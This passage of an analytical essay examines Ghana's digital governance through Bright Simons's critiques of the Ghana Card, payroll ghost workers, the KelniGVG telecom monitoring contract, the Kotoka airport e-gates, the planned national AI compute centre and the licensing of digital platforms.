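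This argument assumes that the checks work, but a lawsuit showed that they were weaker than they looked. On 2 May 2023 Elorm Kwami Gorni, a law student, found that an unknown Vodafone number and a mobile money account were registered under his Ghana Card. Three weeks later the number disappeared from his record, again without his consent. In its defence, Vodafone said that anyone who had a person's card number could complete the first stage of registration, and that the fingerprints agents took at the second stage were "not verified against NIA biometric database". The exercise therefore collected fingerprints from millions of people without using them to confirm their identities.

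In *Elorm Kwami Gorni vrs Vodafone Ghana Limited & 2 Ors* (2026), the Supreme Court of Ghana held, by four judges to one, that Vodafone and the telecoms regulator, the National Communications Authority (NCA), had breached Gorni's privacy. It ordered Vodafone alone to pay him GH¢10,000 in damages. The court did not consider whether the state could make the identity card compulsory.

The NCA told the court that the exercise had led to the deletion of about 11 million fraudulently linked SIMs. In April 2023 its director-general had given the same figure for active but unregistered SIMs. If these were largely the same SIMs, the regulator was counting people who had no card or had missed the deadline together with fraudsters, and the exercise reduced fraud less than its claim implied.

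### Ghost workers with genuine cards

The government also promoted the card as a way to remove "ghosts" from the public payroll. On 19 November 2023 Simons posted that IMANI had investigated this claim and found that insiders enrol the ghosts, "some of whom also have Ghana Cards". The posts, as quoted in GhanaWeb's *Some 'ghosts' in public service have Ghana Cards* (2023), did not include the sample size, the number of cases or the method IMANI used to match payroll names to cards.

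The mechanism he described is easier to confirm. Public workers should be paid only if they are real and still doing the job. A fingerprint can establish that they are real, but the payroll office relies on managers to confirm each month that staff are at their posts. A teacher who has moved abroad still has genuine fingerprints and a valid card, and continues to be paid if the head teacher keeps confirming their attendance. Simons therefore wanted better staff appraisal and tighter personnel management instead of another biometric system.

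Six months later the state's anti-corruption prosecutor and the department that runs the payroll published an investigation of schools and a hospital in northern Ghana. The Office of the Special Prosecutor's *Report of Investigation* (2024) describes managers who confirmed people as staff when they knew them to be dead or retired, and others who used dead officials' login details to do the same. The payroll also included monthly salaries for staff at a school that did not exist. The investigators traced GH¢2.85 million a month in unearned pay. They did not report how many of the ghost workers had Ghana Cards, so their findings support Simons on the role of insiders but do not prove his claim about the cards. They also had banks withhold the pay of 1,265 people they considered high-risk, then cleared 1,020 of them, which is a good reason for caution about stopping anyone's salary because a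 database has flagged them.

Simons went too far when he suggested that the Ghana Card was useless here. MyJoyOnline reported that an earlier comparison with the NIA's register had uncovered 533 names with more than one payroll account, the kind of fraud that biometrics can detect. Biometric Update's *Biometric audit finds thousands of ghost workers on Ghana's public service payroll* (2022) gives Bawumia's figure for the comparison's bigger result, 148,060 workers out of 601,000 whose data matched nothing in the register. That result was less clear, because the article explains that these workers had no Ghana Card, and a real nurse without a card would have counted as a mismatch too.

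The government pressed ahead with the card, and in January 2024 Bawumia launched a permanent link between the payroll and the NIA's register. Within a month the Controller and Accountant-General said no ghost names were left. GhanaWeb's *Bawumia vs Controller* (2024) reported that the Controller's department planned a "No Ghana Card, No Pay" rule from March. allAfrica's *Individuals Who Validate 'Ghost Names' Will Be Held Liable* reported that in July 2025 the Controller's successor said dead, departed and long-absent staff still appeared on the payroll despite the link, and blamed failures in the monthly confirmation. The same month, the finance minister told Parliament that auditors had failed to verify 14,000 workers and had found tens of thousands of former staff still drawing salaries, according to the Information Services Department (2025). The new government had reason to criticise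 its predecessor's system, but its diagnosis was close to the one Simons had given in 2023.

### Monitoring the phone networks

In 2018 the state gave the company KelniGVG a five-year, $89 million contract to build a platform for monitoring phone companies. The phone companies pay tax on their traffic, and officials wanted to verify the figures they reported. IMANI as an institution campaigned against the contract, and its president, Franklin Cudjoe, was the main spokesman.

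One of the platform's tasks was to catch SIM-box fraud, in which criminals route international calls through local SIM cards to avoid higher charges. KelniGVG placed about 5,000 test calls a day from 57 countries to its own SIMs and checked how they arrived. Peace FM Online reported that it found and blocked 3,930 fraudulent SIMs this way before it was connected to any phone company. This useful part of the work therefore needed no access to customers' records.

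Monitoring traffic and mobile money did require a connection. Owusu-Ekuful later said the platform was connected to the billing nodes of all the phone companies, which work out what each customer owes, according to Commsrisk's *Ghana's Telecoms Tax Monitoring Platform Goes Live*, a hostile commentary in a trade publication. Billing relies on call detail records, which list who called whom, when and for how long. The records don't include what was said, but regular calls to a clinic, a lawyer and a debt collector reveal a good deal about the caller. A 2018 commentary on MyJoyOnline pointed out that KelniGVG's foreign parent advertised its technology, which organises such records, for "national security analyses and investigations".

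Ghanaian law forbids any monitoring system capable of recording or tapping content. According to Global Voices, the phone companies' association, the Ghana Chamber of Telecommunications, said that this platform had that capability. The government denied that the system could spy on anyone, and added a filtering server so that KelniGVG would receive only signalling information, the data that networks exchange to set up calls. A launch statement in 2018 said that the platform couldn't match numbers with names. That became less reassuring after the SIM exercise gave the NCA, which also hosts the monitoring centre, a database linking phone numbers to Ghana Cards. Combining the two sets of records is now technically much easier, though that doesn't mean anyone has done it.

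IMANI first objected to the contract's cost. In May 2018 it petitioned Bawumia to cancel the contract because two other companies were already doing the work, as GhanaWeb's *Abrogate wasteful GVG/Kelni contract* (2018) reported. Owusu-Ekuful replied that the government had ended those contracts and was saving $1.1 million a month. That figure was the difference between the $2.6 million a month the old contractors had cost and the roughly $1.5 million KelniGVG cost for more services, but it left out the cost of switching. Subah, one of the old contractors, sued, and the tax authority agreed to pay it GH¢124.4 million plus the value of its equipment, which industry estimates put at over GH¢100 million. Most of the GH¢124.4 million was for work Subah had already done, so only the rest of the settlement counts as a cost of switching.

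IMANI also went to court, and in October 2018 Cudjoe announced a partial settlement that set up a privacy committee and allowed the Chamber to check that the platform monitored signals and not content. Nyabor's *KelniGVG set to operate as GRA prepares to settle Subah with GHS200m* (2018) reports that he avoided a formal consent judgment to keep IMANI's separate value-for-money complaint alive at CHRAJ, the state's human rights and anti-corruption commission. Cudjoe argued that a court would have ordered much the same technical checks. IMANI took privacy seriously enough to win an independent audit, but it was willing to settle that issue while still contesting the cost.

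A stronger ruling on privacy came from a different case, which Kwarteng Arthur brought after a presidential order in March 2020 required phone companies to give KelniGVG customer data for tracing Covid-19 contacts. The High Court accepted most of the order but found that KelniGVG's request for "unhashed" mobile money details, which were not scrambled to hide customers' identities, violated his privacy. The Court of Appeal of Ghana upheld the damages of GH¢20,000 against the NCA in *Francis Kwarteng Arthur vrs Ghana Telecom Co. Ltd* (2023). The courts were judging the emergency order, not the 2018 contract. But critics had warned that the platform could serve purposes beyond tax, and within two years of the contract the government had tried to use its operator for contact tracing.

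In April 2025 a new minister, Samuel Nartey George, said he would not renew the contract because running the platform now took 84 percent of the revenue it generated, up from 28 percent in 2018. Selorm Branttie, an IMANI vice-president, welcomed the decision and called the contract a "giant scam" that had also exposed people's data, according to GhanaWeb's *Kelni GVG contract was a scam* (2025). George blamed rising costs, but Cudjoe was still quoting a fee of $1.5 million a month that May. If the fee had hardly changed, the revenue must have fallen by about two-thirds. That would fit GSMA's *Traffic Monitoring* (2022), which found that international call traffic had declined in most of the African countries it surveyed and that such platforms were poor value. GSMA represents mobile operators, which have an interest in avoiding monitoring, but the minister's figures also suggest that the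 platform had become poor value.

In *Privacy and anti-surveillance advocacy*, Smith Oduro-Marfo (2023) examined three Ghanaian surveillance disputes and found that campaigners talked more about corruption and value for money than about privacy. He considers this a rational choice, because waste shocks the public more, but also a risky one, because a government can answer the objection by making surveillance cheaper. The KelniGVG case fits his argument well, since a new contractor with the same access at half the price would meet most of IMANI's original complaint.

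Oduro-Marfo's earlier dissertation, *Surveillance for Development* (2021), helps explain why privacy attracts so little attention. He found broad agreement in Ghana, inside and outside government, that the state must be able to identify people to tax them fairly and deliver services. Anyone who objects can seem to be obstructing development. Simons's argument about exclusion is less open to that charge than IMANI's campaign against KelniGVG was, because he accepts the goal and asks who will be left out. Oduro-Marfo and Falconer reported a form of exclusion that Simons did not mention in these interventions. Fulani people and residents of Zongo communities, which are historically Muslim migrant neighbourhoods, complained that registration officers had turned them away on suspicion of being foreign. The correct procedure was to let them apply and then challenge the application formally.

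### The rules since June 2026

Regulations in force since 9 June 2026 address the weakness that Gorni's case exposed. An organisation that checks a Ghana Card must now match the holder's biometrics against the card's chip or the national register. It may no longer rely on looking at the card, or keep a photocopy, scan or photograph of it. Organisations that do not comply face fines of GH¢6,000 to GH¢24,000 and suspension from the verification platform, according to *Ghana Moves to Biometric Verification of the Ghana Card* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Templars. The minister gave organisations until 2 November 2026 to prepare.

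The ban on copies should reduce identity theft, since thousands of shops and offices will no longer hold images of people's cards. Compulsory matching also makes it harder to register a SIM with somebody else's card number. But matching worsens the sole-document problem for anyone whose fingerprints won't scan, and makes every organisation more dependent on the NIA's systems. When the NIA disconnected the tax agency in 2025 over an alleged debt, officials could in principle have checked cards by eye instead, but that is now illegal. The obvious safeguard is to check against the card's chip, which doesn't require the central database. However, the organisation must have an approved reader and the customer must have brought the card.

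The government also wants to give the police and security services easier access to the register. In 2025 it sent Parliament an amendment that would place the NIA permanently under the Interior Ministry and give security agencies direct access. Yayra Koku, the NIA's acting head, said the access would be defined and not arbitrary, and that the change would help police track suspects. Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *Ghana seeks to restructure digital ID authority for enhanced law enforcement* wanted a court order for each use. They have reason to worry, because existing law already allows the NIA to share data without consent for national security, a term Oduro-Marfo and Falconer considered dangerously subjective. Direct access would remove a further check, because security agencies would no longer have to ask the NIA for records, which it could refuse to provide.

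Much therefore depends on the planned data protection bill, but in July 2026 Templars was still directing clients to the 2012 Act. Oduro-Marfo and Falconer identified several gaps that a new law could close. The NIA had not published the required rules on how long organisations may keep identity data, and the identity laws gave people no right to have their data deleted. The minister could also demand new kinds of personal information by regulation, which usually receives less scrutiny in Parliament than a bill. Oduro-Marfo and Falconer recommended that Parliament itself approve any new compulsory use of the card, and that the law accept other state documents from people without the card.

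## Airport gates, AI computing and the rules for digital platforms

On 3 December 2024, four days before he lost the presidential election, Bawumia opened six electronic gates in the arrivals hall of Kotoka International Airport in Accra. A traveller scans an identity document to open the first set of doors, and a biometric match opens the second. In *Veep Bawumia unveils E-Gates at KIA*, Arthur-Mensah called the gates home-grown technology, developed jointly by several state bodies and Margins.

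The next day, Simons wrote in a MyJoyOnline essay that Ghana had already bought the same thing. He said the World Bank had put about $20 million into a border system with gates, and none of it was working. According to Simons, Bawumia's office had repackaged the same features as a $240 million project for Margins and wanted an $11 tax on air travellers to pay for it. When immigration officials balked at the tax, he wrote, the office suggested using the existing earnings of the airport company and the Immigration Service.

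### The gates Ghana already had

The first gates date from March 2018. Biometric Update's *Biometric eGates rolled out at Kotoka International Airport in Ghana* put the project's cost at $18 million and named the digital security company Gemalto as a contractor, with two partners. Gemalto later became part of the French group Thales, which says the order included ten gates at Kotoka, border control equipment at six ports of entry, an online visa portal and a central system for matching fingerprints.

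The money came from eTransform, a World Bank programme to put Ghanaian government services online. The gates stood in Terminal 2, but the state wanted them in Terminal 3. The World Bank's *Combined Project Information Documents / Integrated Safeguards Datasheet* (2020) gives $16.3 million as the original allocation for the immigration work and proposes another $2.9 million to move the gates and extend the supplier's support. The sum, $19.2 million, is close to Simons's total. But he wrote that $16 million "had been spent" by 2019, and the document shows only what was budgeted. He also claimed that the Bank had paid for the features twice, but the second amount was for moving and maintaining the gates.

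Simons said he spent two years investigating at the airport and inside the security services before concluding that nothing worked. In June 2024, allAfrica reported more cautiously that the government had not fully deployed the system, six years after its expected launch.

The World Bank's records are weak evidence to the contrary. *Restructuring Paper on a Proposed Project Restructuring of GH eTransform Ghana* (2023) lists a combined target of 100,000 transactions for the immigration system and the government's online procurement system, and does not include it among the targets the programme was missing. It also lists no immigration work as unfinished or cancelled, which suggests that the Bank considered that work done. But the procurement system alone could have accounted for most of the transactions.

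The Bank also had a loose standard for what counted as a working system. Its 2020 document said that a paperless system for Parliament had gone live that March, but three years later the Bank was cancelling the rest of the system's budget because Parliament and the supplier couldn't agree on the final acceptance tests. It is therefore plausible, as Simons claims, that a donor can mark a project as delivered while its intended users go without, though his "NONE!" goes further than the other evidence supports.

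### How Margins got the work

Simons traced the decisive moves to 2023. According to his essay, Margins used its influence in Bawumia's office to block a rival contractor, Securiport, and the launch was meant to tie the next government to a deal that Parliament had not approved. His evidence was a breakdown of the project that he said Bawumia's office had approved, along with unnamed sources in that office and in the security services. The sources may well be right, but outsiders cannot check what they told him. The timing of the launch fits his account, but it also fits a simpler one, since any candidate would like to open a new project in the week of an election.

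Bawumia gave a different date, saying at the launch that the state had contracted Margins four years earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Ghana unveils biometric border management system, e-gates at main airport*. That would put the contract in about 2020, the year in which the World Bank approved extra money for the programme that included moving the old gates. If Bawumia was right, Simons was wrong about when Margins came in but had a stronger case about duplication, because the state was arranging to move one set of gates at about the time it ordered another.

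Something similar had happened with the identity card. According to the World Bank's 2020 document, eTransform originally included a digital identity component, but Ghana decided to pay for this itself and asked in mid-2017 for the programme to be restructured. The government turned to Margins at about the same time. Margins contracts therefore twice took over work for which the Bank had set money aside, first on the identity card and then at the airport. This doesn't establish favouritism, because a government can have respectable reasons for preferring a local firm or avoiding a lender's conditions.

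The $240 million figure should be interpreted as carefully as the price of a Ghana Card. Raising that much from an $11 charge would take almost 22 million journeys, and Kotoka handles only a few million passengers a year. The figure therefore probably covers many years of operation, and perhaps other border posts too, since Bawumia promised gates at Kumasi, Tamale and the remaining points of entry. Comparing it with the $20 million that the Bank budgeted for the first system makes the increase look larger than it was. Even so, the government already had ten gates at the airport and should have had to explain why it needed a new long-term contract.

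Larger figures circulated later. NorvanReports' *Bright Simons Questions Exclusivity of Ghana Card in E-Gate Operations*, from January 2025, calls the scheme a $300 million project and attributes a figure of $278 million to Simons. It then reprints the essay in which he wrote $240 million, without explaining the differences. The $278 million is best treated as a later version of his own claim, so it doesn't independently confirm the $240 million.

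On 18 January 2025 Simons raised a new objection, posting that the gates accepted only the Ghana Card and so shut out most of the people who pass through the airport. He asked the immigration authorities whether this was true. At the launch, MyJoyOnline had described the gates as accessible with the Ghana Card. Simons argued that gates should follow a country's entry rules, so Ghana's should read the passports of citizens of other West African states, who can enter without a visa.

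Readers of NorvanReports replied that Belgium and Britain also restrict their gates. Many countries do, but those gates read passports, and Britain's admit several foreign nationalities. Ghana launched a chip passport in the same month as its gates. If Simons was right, a Ghanaian with the new passport but no Ghana Card still had to queue for an officer. That is strange for a system meant to shorten queues, and it gives people another reason to get a card from Margins.

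### Foreign control as a reason to buy

Simons thought supporters of the new project had exploited a fear of foreigners. The United States largely paid for Ghana's existing immigration system, and American contractors provided technical support. Simons denied that this put the Americans in control. He wrote that the Immigration Service kept the data on its own servers, and that only "pure indolence and neglect" had delayed a plan to hand technical support over to Ghanaians. In his view, the American role gave well-connected businesspeople a "perfect pretext" to sell the state its sovereignty back. The World Bank's system had addressed the same worry. Ghana Business News reported that the Immigration Service would continue to own the traveller data in that system.

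This is a good argument against the Margins deal, but it fits badly with Simons's view that the state's ownership of the Ghana Card data is meaningless. By that standard, having servers in Accra doesn't give the state control if they depend on American technicians, so to be consistent he would have to concede that the worry about the Americans was partly sound. His better point is that replacing a foreign contractor with a Ghanaian one leaves the state just as dependent, and that finishing the planned handover to Ghana's own staff would have reduced that dependence, probably for much less money.

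### The AI compute centre

The government that replaced Bawumia's has its own sovereignty project. On 31 March 2026 Samuel Nartey George, the communications minister, announced that the cabinet had approved $250 million for a national AI compute centre, a data centre for training or running AI models (News Ghana, *Ghana Commits US$250 Million to Build National AI Compute Centre*, 2026). President John Mahama launched a National AI Strategy on 24 April. According to Nutsugah's *Ghana to invest $250m in AI Centre, launch national strategy* (2026), the strategy comes with another $20 million for its early stages and aims to build a national AI "ecosystem" by 2035, with wider literacy and access.

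Simons questioned George about the centre at a forum that the broadcaster JoyNews held on 21 October 2026. He began with the price of power, saying that nobody builds such a centre unless electricity costs roughly 3 to 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour. If Ghana's centre paid 10 to 12 cents, it would have to charge users more or rely on subsidies. Ghanamma's *Bright Simons questions Sam George on feasibility of Ghana’s AI compute centre* (2026), a syndicated account of the exchange, indicates that the minister himself had cited the lower range.

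Suppose the centre draws a constant 10 megawatts, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, not taken from the government's plans. It would use 87.6 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $3.5 million at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour and $9.6 million at 11 cents, a difference of $6.1 million. If the state also wrote off its $250 million over five years, at $50 million a year, the higher power price would raise the total annual cost by about 11 percent.

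That would hurt a centre competing for foreign customers. It matters less for one built to keep government data at home, because ministers might reasonably decide that security is worth a subsidy. They should then say so and put the subsidy in the budget. Idle machines would be a bigger financial risk than expensive power, because a half-idle centre costs nearly twice as much per unit of work as a fully used one.

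Simons also doubted that the electricity supply would be reliable. *Powering Ghana* (Boadu, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Ghana's power plants had a combined capacity of 5,818 megawatts. It puts the reserve margin at almost 25 percent, above the 18 percent benchmark, and attributes the country's power problems to costs and gas supply. A 10-megawatt centre would need less than 0.2 percent of that capacity. But spare capacity doesn't help when there is no fuel or when local lines fail. Ghanamma's *Ghana’s AI strategy left out the power sector* (2026), an opinion piece from the Daily Graphic, reports that the state distributor lost 26.88 percent of its electricity in 2025 and that the IMF expected the energy sector to have a shortfall of about $1.1 billion in 2026.

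Simons said that a big data centre needs an "unbelievable" amount of water and recalled Ghana's trouble with a desalination plant. He gave no figure, and the amount depends heavily on the design, because some cooling systems evaporate water all day while others recirculate it and use more electricity. George had himself warned in February, at the opening of a steel mill, that power and water problems threatened industry, as GhanaWeb's *Power, water constraints threaten industrial expansion* (2026) reported.

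### Who would use it

Ghana had tried before to get the state to use locally built email and payroll software, and the entrepreneur Herman Chinery-Hesse had pushed for local products without success. Simons asked what had changed: "Why did Herman fail and why would the Honourable Sam George succeed?"

In making his case for the centre, George told the forum that analysts in ministers' offices were putting classified government material into ChatGPT and Claude, which he called a "critical national risk". He said Ghana's law on keeping data in the country was useless if the government itself relied on foreign models. His answer is a national language model with the working name "Ghana Chat". Ghanamma's *Sam George outlines $270m AI investment in Ghana* (2026), which carries Adom Online's report, quotes him as admitting that it would "definitely not" match the foreign products at first. He expected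 it to improve as people used it.

The leak George describes is serious, and Simons's points about electricity don't address it. But those analysts already have a tool they like, and George proposes to give them a worse one. Chinery-Hesse's experience suggests that officials may not switch. A model also learns from use only if engineers retrain it on what people typed, which here would include the memos George wants to protect. Without waiting for a $250 million building, the state could set rules on what staff may paste into a chatbot and run an existing open model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own servers.

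In Ghana News Agency's *Simba Ghana raises concern over Ghana’s readiness for National AI Strategy Policy* (2026), a critic named Yumzaa also worried about how slowly public institutions adapt, which he said was Ghana's problem, rather than a lack of ability. He noted that Rwanda and Senegal had adopted national AI frameworks earlier. He also saw an opportunity in the data held by the health insurer, the electricity company and the tax authority, which suggests one job a local centre could do that a foreign chatbot couldn't easily take over.

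George also wanted to serve researchers, universities and companies, which now buy computing capacity abroad. He promised them "serious computing infrastructure" within 24 months, when the first phase should be complete, but said it was impossible to meet all of Ghana's AI needs before the government's term ends. Ghanamma's *Phase I of Ghana’s AI data centre to be completed* (2026) adds that the state has run a national data centre in Accra since 2016, with a backup in Kumasi. The World Bank's 2023 paper includes $4.3 million for more cloud storage at the government's data centre. An account of how fully agencies use these facilities would be the best available evidence of whether they would use a new one.

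Simons asked the government to invite memos from think tanks, debate them rigorously and only then choose a design. IMANI would be among those writing memos, but the request is reasonable for a project of this size. In April, Tech Labari was still asking, in *Ghana Announced a $250 Million AI Compute Center. The Details Are Scarce*, how a partnership with the Chinese company Huawei would work. The answer matters to any claim of sovereignty because the partnership carries a risk of lock-in.

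The debate Simons wanted was already late by October, when George told the forum that his ministry was going through procurement for the centre. On 2 November he announced that work had begun, according to Ghanamma's *Ghana Begins Work on National AI Computing Centre* (2026). That account mentions no contractor or building site, so he may have meant the procurement he had described twelve days earlier. If so, the ministry can still publish the expected power demand, the running costs and a list of committed users before it signs a contract.

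### Licences and digital platforms

Simons also defended people who already earn a living through digital platforms at the forum. Ride-hailing drivers and couriers learned to use digital maps on the job, he pointed out, and nobody built schools to teach influencers how to use YouTube. He wanted the state to look first at the obstacles it creates for such people. Ghanamma's *Who Builds Schools to Teach People How to Use WhatsApp?* (2026) reports that he was referring to earlier proposals, which he had opposed, to license ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Bolt, and to discussions about licensing software developers.

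Licensing a company can affect its drivers. The company may recover the fee by charging drivers a higher commission, or drop those whose cars and papers don't meet the new standard. If the terms are bad enough, it may leave the country, and its drivers would suddenly lose their customers. People with little money to spare suffer first, much as they did when the state accepted only the Ghana Card for SIM registration.

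There is still a decent case for licensing ride-hailing. A passenger getting into a stranger's car can't check the brakes, the insurance or the driver's record, and someone injured in a crash needs a company they can take to court. Taxi drivers who pay for permits can also fairly complain if their competitors don't. The case for licensing every software developer is much weaker, because most programs can't injure anyone and customers can try them before paying. Buyers of hospital or payroll systems can demand qualifications in the contract without everyone who writes code needing a licence.

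Ghanamma's *Government is an impediment rather than an enabler* (2026) summarises Simons's advice as avoiding licensing requirements that nobody has properly considered. This advice is easy to agree with, but it leaves open which requirements would be acceptable.

### His 2024 forecast about AI

His confidence in self-taught users is slightly at odds with a forecast he made in early 2024. In *The AI Winter is not coming*, Simons responded to an IMF estimate that 40 percent of jobs are exposed to AI, which he said CNN had misreported as 40 percent disrupted. He argued that cars spread fairly well through Africa because drivers, garages and petrol stations could each decide independently, while railways did not because they need investors, governments and users to act together. He thought AI was becoming more like the railways.

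He therefore predicted that AI would displace jobs more slowly than people assumed, and that over the medium term the work of spreading it would create more jobs than automation destroyed. He thought fragmented African economies might miss the early gains, but that the gap with the leading countries would widen more slowly than the difference in resources implied, giving well-coordinated countries time to catch up.

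Simons's point about coordination has held up only in part. George's analysts adopted ChatGPT and Claude without a national plan, and against what George regards as the national interest, so individual use has spread more as cars or WhatsApp did. But Simons was writing about "deep societal absorption", and a hospital or tax office that wants to rebuild its work around AI still needs clean records, trained staff, steady power and legal permission all at once. His forecast about jobs is harder to judge because he gave no dates or numbers.
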